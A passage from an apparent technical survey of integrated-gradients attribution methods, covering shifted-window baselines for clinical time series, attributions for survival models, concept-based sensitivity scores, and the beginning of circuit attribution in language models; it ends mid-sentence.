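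For example, a model might read the last three hourly lactate values and compute a score with weights of 0.1 for the oldest, 0.2 for the middle one and 0.7 for the newest. From hour 0 to hour 4 the values are 4, 4, 2, 2 and 5. The window ending at hour 3 contains 4, 2 and 2, which gives a score of 2.2. The window ending at hour 4 contains 2, 2 and 5, which gives 4.1, a rise of 1.9.

| Hour | Lactate | Status | Score at hour 3 | Score at hour 4 | Difference |
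|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Dropped | 0.4 | – | −0.4 |
| 2 | 2 | Shared | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 2 | Shared | 1.4 | 0.4 | −1.0 |
| 4 | 5 | New | – | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Total | | | 2.2 | 4.1 | 1.9 |

These attributions use a baseline of zero. They are complete, but they are large partly because the window moved. If the lactate had been 2 at every hour, the score would not have changed, but hour 4 would still get +1.4 and the other three hours would together get −1.4. A doctor would see a large positive attribution for an unchanged result in a patient whose risk hadn't changed.

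### Shifted windows as baselines

Kim and colleagues address this with SWING (Shifted Window Integrated Gradients), which replaces the zero baseline with the patient's own earlier windows. It has three components:

- *Past baselines.* Each prediction gets as its baseline the window from one step earlier. For predictions at T₁ and T₂, these are the windows ending at T₁ − 1 and T₂ − 1.
- *Four paths.* With two different baselines, simply subtracting the two explanations would leave the difference between the baseline outputs unexplained. SWING therefore runs a path from each baseline to each of the two actual windows.
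- *A route through history.* If a baseline and a window are several steps apart, the path passes through every window in between, with a short straight line from each to the next. This keeps the intermediate inputs close to states the patient was really in.

Writing X₁ and X₂ for the actual windows and B₁ and B₂ for their baselines, the attribution is

½[IG(B₁→X₂) + IG(B₂→X₂)] − ½[IG(B₁→X₁) + IG(B₂→X₁)]

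Completeness follows by replacing each IG term with the change in output along its path:

½[f(X₂) − f(B₁) + f(X₂) − f(B₂)] − ½[f(X₁) − f(B₁) + f(X₁) − f(B₂)] = f(X₂) − f(X₁)

Both baseline outputs cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. SWING also satisfies implementation invariance. Swapping the two times changes the sign of every attribution, so a recovery and the corresponding deterioration have attributions of equal size and opposite sign.

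In the lactate example, SWING gives 2.1 to hour 4, −0.2 to hour 3 and zero to hours 1 and 2. The 2.1 is the weight of the newest value, 0.7, times the rise in lactate from 2 to 5. A carry-forward baseline would also give hour 4 an attribution of 2.1 but would leave the −0.2 unexplained, whereas SWING's attributions sum to the full 1.9. If the lactate had stayed at 2 throughout, all of SWING's attributions would be zero.

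However, SWING assigns the −0.2 to hour 3, even though the score fell by this amount because the value of 4 from hour 1 left the window. Its timing is therefore less reliable than its totals. All four paths follow the same series of windows, so adding up a variable's attributions over time cancels the shared stretches and leaves IG along the windows from T₁ to T₂. The earlier baselines affect only how a variable's total is spread over the hours, so a doctor who mainly wants to know which variable changed could use this simpler calculation.

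### Test results

Kim and colleagues compared SWING with the 14 adapted methods. The main test used an LSTM network that reads 48 hours of MIMIC-III data and predicts whether the patient will die within the next 24 hours. They used two measures from Jang and colleagues, CPD and its counterpart, CPP. CPP adds up the changes in g as the 50 lowest-ranked cells are removed one by one. It should be low, because removing unimportant cells should have little effect on g. The table gives the values multiplied by 1,000 for different gaps between the two predictions. The researchers could not run WinIT, which estimates how past observations affect later predictions, for the longest gap.

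| Gap | Measure | IG | TIMING | WinIT | SWING |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | CPD (higher is better) | 13.4 | 15.0 | 19.6 | 23.9 |
| 1 hour | CPP (lower is better) | 33.6 | 31.2 | 29.2 | 17.8 |
| 6 hours | CPD | 44.2 | 52.8 | 53.0 | 51.5 |
| 6 hours | CPP | 91.7 | 87.9 | 91.2 | 61.9 |
| 24 hours | CPD | 45.8 | 58.8 | – | 41.1 |
| 24 hours | CPP | 103.5 | 97.9 | – | 60.3 |

For predictions one hour apart, SWING clearly performs best on both measures. The same is true with a convolutional network and a transformer, and on a second dataset for predicting sepsis. Most hourly changes in risk are tiny, but SWING also performs best when the prediction changes by at least 10 percentage points, with a CPD of 397, compared with 341 for WinIT and 281 for IG.

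Kim and colleagues write that the methods' CPD scores converge at longer gaps, but at 24 hours SWING's score is 30 per cent below TIMING's and also below that of ordinary IG. SWING remains much better on CPP. Longer gaps matter in practice because a doctor's last visit was often more than an hour ago. The comparison by Hardt and colleagues covered 2 to 12 hours.

The researchers also removed SWING's components one at a time, at the 24-hour gap. When they used a single path from each baseline to its own window, CPD improved from 41.1 to 55.0, but CPP worsened from 60.3 to 71.0. This simpler version generally isn't complete, whereas SWING's four paths guarantee that the attributions add up to the correct total. The four paths also rank unimportant cells better, but they rank the most important ones worse.

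The test probably favours SWING. Kim and colleagues remove a cell by replacing its value with the one before it, which gives more realistic records than zeros or averages. SWING's baselines also consist of earlier values. A cell that repeats the previous hour's value usually gets little attribution from SWING, and removing it doesn't change the prediction. Medical records contain many such cells because software fills gaps by copying old results. This could explain much of SWING's advantage on CPP. It doesn't make the ranking wrong, but a method that starts from zero measures something somewhat different and will score worse in a test built around past values.

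SWING took 0.35 seconds per explanation, compared with 0.08 for IG, about the increase expected from using four paths. This is fast enough for hourly hospital data. Unlike Hardt and colleagues, the researchers did not ask clinicians to rate the explanations. Instead, they showed selected cases that fit medical knowledge, such as a sharp drop in blood pressure that SWING identified as raising the risk.

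### Continuous monitoring

Computing time matters more when new data arrive every few seconds. *AdaptiveDeltaXAI* (Rajkumar, Amure and colleagues, 2026) applies SWING to monitoring computers in a data centre, where a neural network turns readings such as temperature and power use into an anomaly score every ten seconds. The system computes a new explanation only if the score departs unusually far from its recent average, the inputs start to change at an unusual rate, or the last explanation is more than 60 steps old. Otherwise it shows the previous explanation and labels it as old.

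On an artificial 48-hour stream, the system computed a new explanation at about 8 per cent of steps for temperature and 5 per cent for power. In a shorter timing test, with new explanations at 17 per cent of steps, the average time per step fell from 62.6 to 9.8 milliseconds. But the system computed no new explanation during one of the 13 anomalies in the test period. An old explanation describes an earlier change, and its attributions need not add up to the latest change, so the label is essential.

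Rajkumar and colleagues also tested whether SWING identifies the inputs behind a change in the score. For 50 moments during temperature anomalies, they set the highest-ranked readings in both the earlier and the later window to zero (the average value after rescaling) and measured how much the difference between the two scores shrank. The average reduction was −0.015 for SWING, which means that removing its top readings made the difference slightly larger. It was 0.024 for IG with a zero baseline and 0.026 for a Shapley-based method. SWING's estimated gaps from these two methods were unlikely to be due to chance alone, although the calculation treated neighbouring moments as independent.

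This contradicts the *Delta-XAI* results, but the two tests replace readings differently. Rajkumar and colleagues set them to zero, which matches the baseline of ordinary IG, while *Delta-XAI* fills in past values, which matches SWING's. Rajkumar and colleagues also wrote their own version of SWING, with baselines five steps back instead of one, and did not check it against the original. Their test covers a single trained network and artificial data, so it is weaker evidence than the hospital experiments. Still, it suggests that SWING's lead depends on how the test replaces missing values. Running both kinds of replacement on the same hospital model would show how large this effect is.

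## Survival models and attributions for each time horizon

A survival model uses one set of patient data to predict the probability of surviving past each future time t, such as one, five or ten years. Time is therefore part of the output, whereas in the methods described so far it is part of the input or separates one prediction from the next. The attributions can differ between time horizons even when the input is fixed, for example a patient's age, a genetic test and one biopsy image.

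Researchers use survival models because most studies end, or lose contact with patients, before everyone has died. If a patient leaves after two years, researchers know only that the patient lived at least that long. Statisticians call such a record censored. It has no known label for training a classifier to predict death within five years, but a survival model can still learn from the two years.

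### Survival functions and hazards

Let T be the time until the event, here death. The survival function is the probability that a patient with features x lives past time t:

S(t | x) = P(T > t | x)

It starts at 1 and never rises. The hazard is the rate of death at time t among patients who are still alive:

h(t | x) = lim P(t ≤ T < t + Δ | T ≥ t, x) / Δ, as Δ shrinks to 0

A hazard of 0.1 per year means that about 0.8 per cent of the surviving patients die in the next month. Adding up the hazard over time gives the cumulative hazard H(t | x), and the survival function follows from it:

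S(t | x) = exp(−H(t | x)), where H(t | x) = ∫₀ᵗ h(u | x) du

The classic survival model is the Cox model, h(t | x) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ). The term h₀(t) is called the baseline hazard, but it is a function of time and not a baseline in the IG sense. Each feature multiplies the hazard by a factor that is the same at all times, so the ratio between two patients' hazards is constant, a property called proportional hazards. DeepSurv replaces the weighted sum with a neural network's output but keeps proportional hazards. Two other networks drop this assumption. CoxTime takes time as an additional input, and DeepHit divides the future into intervals and predicts the probability of death in each.

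### One attribution curve per feature

Langbein, Koenen and Wright (2025), in *Gradient-based Explanations for Deep Learning Survival Models*, apply IG separately at each time horizon. If F(t | x) is the chosen output, such as the survival probability, the attribution of feature i at time t is

IGᵢ(t, x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(t | x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The path from the baseline x′ to the input x is the same for every t, and only the output changes. Plotting the results against t gives one curve per feature. Completeness holds at every horizon:

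Σᵢ IGᵢ(t, x) = F(t | x) − F(t | x′)

The feature curves therefore add up to the gap between the patient's survival curve and the baseline's.

GradSHAP(t), from the same paper, averages these attributions over baselines drawn at random from the data, as expected gradients does for a single output. Its curves add up to F(t | x) − E[F(t | x′)], so the reference is the average of many patients' survival curves.

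### A constant effect with a changing curve

Suppose the baseline patient has a constant hazard of 0.1 per year, and a single feature doubles it to 0.2. Since only one feature changes, its attribution at time t is the whole difference in survival, e^(−0.2t) − e^(−0.1t).

| Years | Survival at baseline | Survival with the feature | Attribution, survival | Attribution, log hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
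| 1 | 0.9048 | 0.8187 | −0.086 | 0.693 |
| 7 | 0.4966 | 0.2466 | −0.250 | 0.693 |
| 30 | 0.0498 | 0.0025 | −0.047 | 0.693 |

The feature doubles the hazard throughout, but its attribution for survival triples between years 1 and 7 and then shrinks to less than a fifth of its peak. The survival curves with and without the feature can differ much only in the middle years, because everyone is alive at the start and almost everyone has died after many years. A changing attribution curve therefore doesn't by itself show that a feature's effect on the hazard varies over time.

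The attributions are still correct, because the feature does lower the chance of surviving seven years by 25 percentage points and the chance of surviving thirty years by fewer than 5. A patient making decisions about the next few years may want this information. But the shrinking curve does not mean that the feature becomes less harmful to patients who are still alive.

Comparing the shapes of several IG curves is more informative. In a Cox model, survival depends on the features only through their weighted sum, so the slope of survival with respect to feature i is βᵢ times a factor that is the same for every feature. With a single baseline, all the IG curves therefore have the same shape and differ only in size and sign. In DeepSurv this holds only approximately, because the network's response to a feature can change along the path.

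Averaging over baselines removes even this regularity, so a GradSHAP(t) curve can change sign even when all hazard ratios are constant. Take a patient with a hazard of 0.1 and two reference patients with hazards of 0.05 and 0.2, where the differences again come from a single feature. The average attribution is +0.020 at 1 year but −0.058 at 20 years. At 1 year, the high-risk reference patient lowers the average reference survival below the patient's. By year 20, that reference patient has almost no chance of being alive, but the low-risk one still has a 37 per cent chance, which raises the average above the patient's 14 per cent.

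### Attributing the log hazard

To see whether a model has learned an effect that varies over time, we can attribute the logarithm of the hazard instead. In a model with proportional hazards, log h(t | x) is log h₀(t) plus a term that doesn't depend on time. Subtracting the baseline's output cancels log h₀(t), so every IG curve is flat. In the example, the curve stays at ln 2, or 0.693. A curve that isn't flat shows that the model departs from proportional hazards.

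Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models*, study this difference between scales more generally. They prove that in a Cox model with independent features, the hazard and the survival function contain interactions that the log hazard doesn't. For instance, if two features each double a hazard of 0.1, either one alone lowers seven-year survival by 0.250. Adding the second lowers it by only another 0.186, because fewer patients are left to die. IG gives each feature half the total, −0.218, which hides the interaction.

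Even on the log-hazard scale, it can be hard to tell which feature has the time-varying effect. Langbein and Baniecki's team simulated a model in which the interaction between two features changed over time but their separate effects did not. Part of the change appeared in one feature's separate effect. They still recommend the log hazard for recovering a model's structure, but note that hazards and survival probabilities are more relevant to clinicians.

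### Reducing a curve to one number

A doctor may want a single ranking of features instead of a set of curves. In their 2025 paper, Langbein and colleagues divide each feature's absolute attribution at time t by the sum over all features, then average these shares over time. This gives horizons where the patient and the baseline hardly differ the same weight as those where they differ most. *SurvSHAP(t)* (Krzyziński, Baniecki and colleagues, 2022) computes Shapley values of the survival function at each time and integrates their absolute values over time, so large differences count for more. Both summaries discard the sign, so they don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction.

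Keeping the sign makes the area easier to interpret. The area under a survival curve is the expected survival time, and IG is linear, so the signed area under a feature's attribution curve is its attribution for expected survival time. In the example, the feature cuts expected survival from 10 years to 5, and the area is −5 years. If the model's predictions stop at some horizon, the signed area is the feature's attribution for the expected time lived up to that horizon.

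### Tests on simulated patients

The 2025 paper tests the methods on data with known effects. In its first experiment, 10,000 simulated patients had one harmful feature, one protective feature and one with no effect, all with constant hazard ratios. The researchers trained DeepSurv, CoxTime and DeepHit and explained the predictions for two randomly chosen patients. The attribution curves rose and fell roughly like parabolas, as in the example above. DeepSurv and CoxTime gave similar curves, which the researchers take as a sign that CoxTime had learned that the effects were constant.

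In the second experiment, the effect of one feature, x₁, changed direction over time. It contributed (−3 + 6 ln t)x₁ to the log hazard, which is protective until t ≈ 1.65 and harmful afterwards. (The direction is wrongly reversed in the paper's main text, but the formula and the survival curves in its appendix agree.) The gradients of survival with respect to x₁ went from positive to negative in CoxTime and DeepHit, but not in DeepSurv, which can't represent such a change.

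The C-index, the usual accuracy score, would not have revealed DeepSurv's failure. It is the share of comparable pairs of patients for which the model correctly predicts who dies first. DeepSurv missed the effect but had the highest C-index, at 0.86, compared with 0.85 for CoxTime and 0.805 for DeepHit.

When a feature's effect on the hazard changes sign, its attribution to survival changes sign later. For two simulated patients who differ only in x₁ (0 or 1), the formula gives survival curves that cross at t ≈ 2.16. Between t = 1.65 and 2.16, x₁ already raises the hazard, but its attribution to survival is still positive because it lowered the hazard earlier.

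The choice of baseline mattered as much here as in other applications. One of the two patients had x₁ = 0.194, above zero but below the average of 0.5. In the plots by Langbein and colleagues, the CoxTime model's attribution of x₁ to survival at later times reached about −0.48 with a zero baseline and +0.39 with the average patient as the baseline. Both are right, because at those times this patient's value is worse for survival than a value of zero but better than the average.

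For the same patient, GradSHAP(t) also produced the misleading change of sign described above. In DeepSurv, one feature's attribution went from more than +0.1 at early times to about −0.15 later, although DeepSurv's hazard ratios are constant by design. It is therefore worth checking the log hazard as well when using GradSHAP(t) to look for time-varying effects. The experiments compare curves with known effects mostly by eye and for only two patients per dataset, so they are more useful as examples of what the methods can reveal than as evidence of how often the methods are right.

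### Speed compared with SurvSHAP(t)

Like other Shapley methods, SurvSHAP(t) works without gradients, but it has to rely on sampling when there are many features.

Langbein, Koenen and Wright measured running times for all three networks with up to about 150 features, using 5, 25 or 50 integration points for GradSHAP(t). The time for SurvSHAP(t) rose steeply with the number of features, and GradSHAP(t) was much faster when there were many features, even with 50 points. GradSHAP(t) attributions summed to the correct total about as accurately as those of SurvSHAP(t), and using more points reduced the error.

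To compare rankings, the researchers simulated five features of increasing importance and explained 300 predictions. GradSHAP(t) and SurvSHAP(t) ranked the features almost identically and mostly in the right order. SurvLIME, which fits a Cox model to the network's predictions near one patient, separated them much less clearly. GradSHAP(t) is faster than SurvSHAP(t) but computes a different quantity. It averages IG attributions, which generally differ from Shapley values when features interact, and on the survival scale features interact even in a Cox model.

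### Combining images with patient data

The researchers also explained a model that predicts survival with diffuse glioma, a type of brain tumour, from microscope images of tumour tissue, age, sex and two genetic markers. An image network, ResNet34, condenses each image into 256 numbers, which a DeepHit model processes together with the other features. The team trained the model on 1,239 samples and tested it on 266, where it achieved a C-index of 0.713.

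Their example is a 43-year-old man whose tumour had a mutation in an IDH gene, which doctors associate with longer survival. The tumour lacked the 1p/19q codeletion, a loss of parts of two chromosomes whose absence is associated with a worse prognosis. GradSHAP(t) gave the IDH mutation a positive attribution at all times and the image a negative one, summed over its pixels. The man's predicted survival was above the dataset average at first and below it later.

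The researchers suggest that the missing codeletion and a diminishing effect of the IDH mutation may explain the later disadvantage. The curves show how the model's survival predictions divide among the features, but they can't show that the mutation's protection weakens over time, because its attribution could shrink in the same way even if its effect on the hazard were constant. DeepHit can represent both a constant and a diminishing effect, and attributing the log hazard would help distinguish them.

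### A heart-failure model with a zero baseline

Rao, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Transformer-based survival model for prediction of all-cause mortality in heart failure*, used IG on a much larger scale. Their model, TRisk, reads a patient's dated diagnoses, drugs and procedures and predicts survival, with a focus on the next 36 months. They developed and tested it on the records of 403,534 heart-failure patients in England. Its C-index was 0.845, compared with 0.728 for a Cox model based on an established heart-failure score. After further training on American hospital data from MIMIC-IV, TRisk had a C-index of 0.802 on that data.

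To explain the risk score, the team computed integrated gradients from a vector of zeros, which they call a neutral reference point, to each patient's record. They then averaged each code's attributions over the patients. Cancers and liver failure were among the largest contributors in both countries, although the established score doesn't include them. Most diseases contributed less the longer ago the patient was first diagnosed, but cancers still raised the predicted risk when first diagnosed more than ten years earlier. This analysis compares times since diagnosis, not prediction horizons, so it doesn't show whether cancer matters more for predicting survival to 12 or to 36 months.

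The result for old cancers is also weaker than it looks. When a code appeared several times, Rao and colleagues kept only its highest attribution but grouped patients by the date the code first appeared. A patient with cancer codes from eleven years ago and last month is therefore grouped with the old cancers, but the attribution may come from last month's code. Some of the apparent long-term effect could reflect cancers that were still under treatment or had returned. Keeping only the highest attribution also favours codes that appear often, and the remaining attributions no longer add up to the patient's score.

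The zero vector is convenient but doesn't represent an actual patient. About 44 per cent of the English patients died within four years, so even an average patient has a high risk. Drawing the baselines from the heart-failure patients themselves would be a more direct way to find out why some of them have a higher risk than others.

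## Attributing a prediction to internal activations and concepts

Attributions for raw features can be too detailed to use. In *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records*, Mincu, Loreaux and colleagues explained a kidney-injury model that takes 70,770 features for each hour of a MIMIC-III record. They ranked the features by occlusion, which removes a feature and measures the change in the prediction. The top feature on average was the presence of an entry for a Bair Hugger, a blanket that blows warm air. A ranking by gradients had little in common with this one except two blood tests of kidney function, urea nitrogen and creatinine. Doctors diagnose kidney injury partly from creatinine, so a high score for it doesn't tell them what to treat. Doctors think in terms of states such as infection, which can affect temperature, heart rate, blood tests and prescriptions at once.

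Completeness allows the scores of related features to be added up, but someone must first decide which features belong together. Another approach is to look for a state inside the network that may already combine the relevant features.

### The integral over a hidden layer

Any layer divides a network into two parts. The lower part, f, turns the input x into a list of activations a = f(x), and the upper part, h, turns the activations into the output, so F(x) = h(f(x)). IG can explain h just as it explains F, with activations in place of features. Activation j gets

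(aⱼ − a′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂h(a′ + α(a − a′))/∂aⱼ dα

Here a′ is the list of activations at the baseline. If a′ = f(x′), the scores again sum to F(x) − F(x′). Scoring diagnosis codes through their embeddings is an example of this method, with the embeddings as the hidden layer.

The path is now a straight line between two lists of activations, and there may be no input that produces the activations in between. Implementation invariance is also weaker, because two networks can compute the same function with different hidden layers and so get different scores. A single activation usually means little to a person, since it may respond to several unrelated things.

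Besides individual activations, IG can score a direction in activation space that a person can name, because completeness holds for any full set of perpendicular directions in that space.

### Concept activation vectors and conceptual sensitivity

Been Kim and colleagues introduced a way to find such directions in 2018, as part of a method called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). A concept activation vector (CAV) takes four steps to build:

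1. Collect examples that show the concept, such as pictures of stripes, and control examples that don't.
2. Run all of them through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations.
4. Take the vector at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept examples, and scale it to length 1. This is the CAV, v.

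Finding a concept activation vector (CAV) does not change the network. To check that the vector's direction did not arise by chance, users train more classifiers on shuffled labels and keep the CAV only if its classifier does significantly better.

Conceptual sensitivity is the slope of the output along the CAV:

CS(a) = ∇h(a) · v

Conceptual sensitivity measures how fast the output rises when the activations move a very small step towards the concept. The TCAV score is the share of examples with a positive sensitivity, so it is a global explanation.

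Conceptual sensitivity is a slope at a single point, so it is also affected by saturation. Suppose the last layer computes a risk σ(0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂), and the CAV is (0, 1). The sensitivity is 0.8 times the slope of the sigmoid, which gives 0.2 at a risk of 50 per cent, 0.072 at 90 per cent and 0.008 at 99 per cent. The concept seems to matter least for the patients at highest risk, even if it is the reason their risk is high. The TCAV score avoids this by using only the sign of the sensitivity, but this gives a tiny effect the same weight as a large one.

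### Concepts in health records

A clinical concept may take hours to develop, unlike stripes in a picture, so Mincu and colleagues define a concept as a trajectory, a window of time during which it appears in a patient's record. They tried training the CAV on the activations at the end of the window, on those at every step within it, and on the difference between the activations at its end and start. The CAV trained on every step generalised best to other times.

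They then compute two numbers at each hour. Alignment is the cosine between the CAV and the change in the activations over the past 24 hours, and it measures whether the patient's state is moving towards the concept. Conceptual sensitivity measures whether the prediction responds to the concept.

Alignment and sensitivity both worked as intended on artificial data with a known answer. The data consisted of 10,000 series with two concepts, each affecting five of the ten features and one of the two labels. Alignment changed from negative to positive when a concept appeared, and for each label, only the relevant concept had a sensitivity clearly different from zero.

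The hospital model was a recurrent network that predicted acute kidney injury within 48 hours, with an AUC of 0.798. The researchers matched the concept and control patients on age, sex, length of stay and other characteristics.

| Concept | Patients compared | Did the network encode it? | Effect on predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury | Stage 2 injury or no injury | Yes, with high accuracy | Positive for all samples |
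| Anti-inflammatory drugs | Injury with or without earlier use of these drugs | Yes, but less clearly | Small |
| Antibiotics, as a sign of infection | Injury with or without earlier use of one of 18 drugs | Yes, with 61–65% accuracy | Present |
| Sex | Women or men, all with injury | Not significantly | Not assessed |

The first concept is deliberately circular and serves only as a check. For anti-inflammatory drugs, alignment just before the injury was similar in patients who had and had not taken them, so this CAV may partly represent the approach of kidney injury. In one patient who received antibiotics, alignment rose close to the injury rather than when the treatment began. The researchers take this as a sign that CAVs don't simply detect individual features, but it could also mean that this CAV represents something other than infection.

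The result for sex doesn't rule out that the model uses it. The groups may have been too varied, or the relevant differences may have fallen outside the window.

Mincu and colleagues also note that their method doesn't link a change in a concept to a change in the prediction. Alignment can show that an infection is developing, and sensitivity can show that the model responds to infection, but a doctor still can't tell how much of a 20-point rise in risk came from the infection. They suggest using Temporal Integrated Gradients, which compares a patient's record with a version in which results have stayed the same since an earlier time. They add that integrated gradients would allow local explanations, because it measures the difference between a prediction and a "neutral decision".

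Explaining a recent rise in risk would require a carry-forward baseline, while explaining why the risk is above or below 50 per cent would require an undecided baseline.

### Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity

Several of the same researchers took up the second suggestion a year later. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, propose Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity (ICS), which replaces the slope at one point with an average along a path:

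ICS = (a − a′) · v × ∫₀¹ ∇h(a′ + α(a − a′)) · v dα

The first factor is the distance the activations move along the CAV, and the integral is the average conceptual sensitivity along that path. The formula is IG for a single direction in a hidden layer. Averaging ICS over many examples gives a global score on the same scale, so users can compare one case with the average for its class.

ICS scores for several concepts generally don't add up to the change in the output, because CAVs can overlap and may leave some directions out. Suppose h(a) = a₁ + a₂ and the activations rise from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so the output rises by 2. A concept with CAV (1, 0) gets a score of 1. For a second concept with CAV (0.6, 0.8), the activations move 1.4 along the CAV and the output has a slope of 1.4 in that direction, so the score is 1.96. The two scores add up to 2.96, which is 48% more than the change in the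 output.

A positive score can mean either that the input has more of a concept that raises the output than the baseline does, or that it has less of a concept that lowers the output. Reversing the CAV flips the sign of both factors, so the score stays the same.

Schrouff and colleagues tried the usual baselines, such as black, white and average images, and an undecided one. They also propose two that depend on the concept:

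- The concept-forgetting baseline moves the activations back along the CAV by a chosen amount λ, so a′ = a − λv.
- The concept-occluding baseline moves them back exactly to the boundary of the classifier used to build the CAV. The classifier is then undecided about whether the concept is present, although the network may still be very sure of its prediction.

### Two cases without an integral

With either of these concept baselines, the activations change only along the CAV. Every direction at right angles to it gets zero, so by completeness the concept gets the whole difference:

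ICS = h(a) − h(a′)

If the probability is 0.9 with the concept and 0.6 without it, the score is the difference, 0.3. This is plain ablation, which removes something and measures the effect. It takes two runs of the upper layers and no gradients, so IG adds nothing here.

A small λ makes every concept seem unimportant, and a very large λ makes every direction seem to matter. Removing a concept from the activations does not necessarily correspond to removing it from the picture. Schrouff and colleagues found that a visually identical picture could produce activations on the opposite side of the concept boundary while the network's prediction stayed the same.

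The other shortcut applies to the last layer of a model with two classes, where the prediction is p = σ(w · a + b). The baseline is the nearest point at which p = 0.5, so the activations move along the direction of the weights w. Let c be the cosine of the angle between w and the CAV, which measures their alignment. Along the CAV, both the distance and the slope are c times what they are along w. The concept therefore gets c² of the total change:

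ICS = c² × (p − 0.5)

For an alignment of 0.8 and a prediction of 0.9, the score is 0.64 × 0.4 = 0.256. The concept accounts for about 26 of the 40 percentage points above an undecided prediction. At an alignment of 0.4, the score would be only 0.064, so a badly estimated CAV can make an important concept look minor.

Because of the squaring, a concept with an alignment of −0.8 also scores 0.256, even though it counts against the diagnosis. The ratio between two concepts' scores is the same for every patient, because only p varies. IG on raw features had the same weakness when the baseline was the nearest undecided input. This version of ICS can therefore rank concepts for the model as a whole, but it can't show that infection mattered more for one patient than for another.

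### Tests on images

Schrouff and colleagues first used pictures of red or green bars, either horizontal or vertical. They trained one network to recognise a bar's orientation and confirmed that changing the colour hardly affected the output. Linear classifiers could still read the colour perfectly from the network's activations, so TCAV rated colour as significant in two of three layers, although the network didn't use it. In the four examples shown, the ICS scores were close to zero for colour and about +50 or −50 percentage points for orientation.

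These pictures also show how hard it is to find an input without information. The orientation network classified a completely white image as vertical with a probability of 100 per cent, and it usually gave one class a very high probability for random noise too.

A harder test used photographs of objects pasted onto scenes. One network identified the object and another identified the scene. For each concept, the researchers took the score in the network whose task depends on it and subtracted the highest score in the other network. A good method should give a clearly positive difference. For TCAV the ideal difference is 0.5, because an irrelevant concept should have a positive sensitivity in half of all cases. The table gives the median differences at the last layer of ResNet50, an image classifier.

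| Concept | TCAV | ICS, concept-forgetting baseline | ICS, black image | ICS, undecided baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Bird | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Dog | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Bamboo forest | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Bedroom | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Bowling alley | 0.06 | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

TCAV's values are mostly 0 or 1 and change when the researchers rebuild the CAV from resampled examples. ICS separates relevant from irrelevant concepts with all three baselines, but the size of the difference varies by a factor of 12 or more. The large values in the second column come from a long step, λ = 100.

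ICS worked much worse in earlier layers. In one of them, even with the concept-forgetting baseline, the difference was clearly above zero for only one of the six concepts. These layers have many more activations, so a limited number of examples doesn't determine the CAV well. With the pictures of bars, cutting the number of examples per activation from 30 to 0.1 reduced the difference from 45 to 15 percentage points. Adding flipped and recoloured copies of the examples helped in most layers.

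### The user study

The researchers also tested whether concept scores help people predict what a model will do. They showed 40 pictures to 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners, who guessed whether an image network would classify each picture as a zebra. All participants got basic information about the network, including its accuracy and some training pictures.

| Explanation | Participants | Average accuracy |
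|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 0.69 |
| Global concept scores | 28 | 0.65 |
| Global and local concept scores | 23 | 0.82 |

Local scores helped mainly on the pictures that the network got right, where accuracy rose from 0.66 to 0.84. Users most need to know what the model is doing when it is wrong, but on the 11 pictures it got wrong, accuracy rose only from 0.68 to 0.74, which could be chance.

Part of the gain may come from the scores revealing the network's prediction. ICS depends on the network's output for the picture, so if the network doesn't classify a picture as a zebra, all the scores tend to be near zero. This happened with a zebra-donkey cross. Participants could have guessed the prediction from the size of the scores without understanding the reasons for it, and some asked whether they could treat zero scores as a sign of a negative prediction. The study also had no group that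 saw only local scores. Its participants judged pictures, not patients, so it doesn't show that concept scores would help doctors.

### Concepts for time series

ICS could be combined with the carry-forward baseline by running the actual and carry-forward records through the network up to the present and using the resulting hidden states as a and a′ in the ICS formula. If the state had moved 2 units along the infection CAV, and the risk rose by an average of 5 percentage points per unit, ICS would attribute 10 points of the rise to infection. Neither the 2020 nor the 2021 paper tested this combination. It would also have the limits of both methods, including that ICS scores don't add up across concepts and that the carry-forward baseline leaves part of the rise unexplained.

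*Guided by Stars* (Ferfoglia, Silvetti and colleagues, 2025) combines time and concepts differently, by building a classifier around statements in temporal logic, such as "at some time between steps 5 and 30, the signal exceeds 0.3". A program generates many candidate statements and keeps a varied set of fairly simple ones. For each new series, the model computes how well the series matches each statement and how unusual that would be for other classes. A small network then predicts the class from these values.

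To explain a prediction, Ferfoglia and colleagues apply IG to the concept values, using a baseline of zero for every concept. They combine the results with the concept values, select the statements that best distinguish the predicted class, and join them with "and". For a global explanation, they collect statements that separate a whole class from the others and join them with "or". They report competitive accuracy on ten datasets, including movement data and electrocardiograms.

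Statements like these are easier to check than a direction in activation space, because anyone can see whether the signal exceeded 0.3. But the concepts are part of the model, so the method can't explain a network that a hospital already uses. It also classifies a complete series and doesn't explain why a prediction changed.

*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) also criticizes IG for producing a flat map of cells with no concepts. It uses sparse autoencoders, which learn directions from a network's activations without labelled examples. People must then interpret each direction, whereas with a CAV they choose the concept first.

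### Components of language models

Researchers also use IG to find which parts of a language model produce a particular behaviour. These models consist of attention heads, which move information between words, and blocks that process each word separately. Each component's output feeds into later components, and researchers call each of these connections an edge. GPT-2 small, an early language model, has 32,491 edges. A circuit is a small set of edges that is enough to reproduce the model's behaviour on a task.

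Activation patching is the direct way to test an edge. For example, the model should continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" and "The key on the cabinet" with "is". The researcher runs the first prompt, replaces the signal on one edge with its value from the second, and measures how much the preference for "are" falls. This takes a separate run for every edge.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all these effects at once by multiplying the difference between the two signals by the slope of the output for the original prompt. It therefore suffers from saturation. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, replaced the single slope with an average, in a method called EAP-IG. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives the version for a whole component c:

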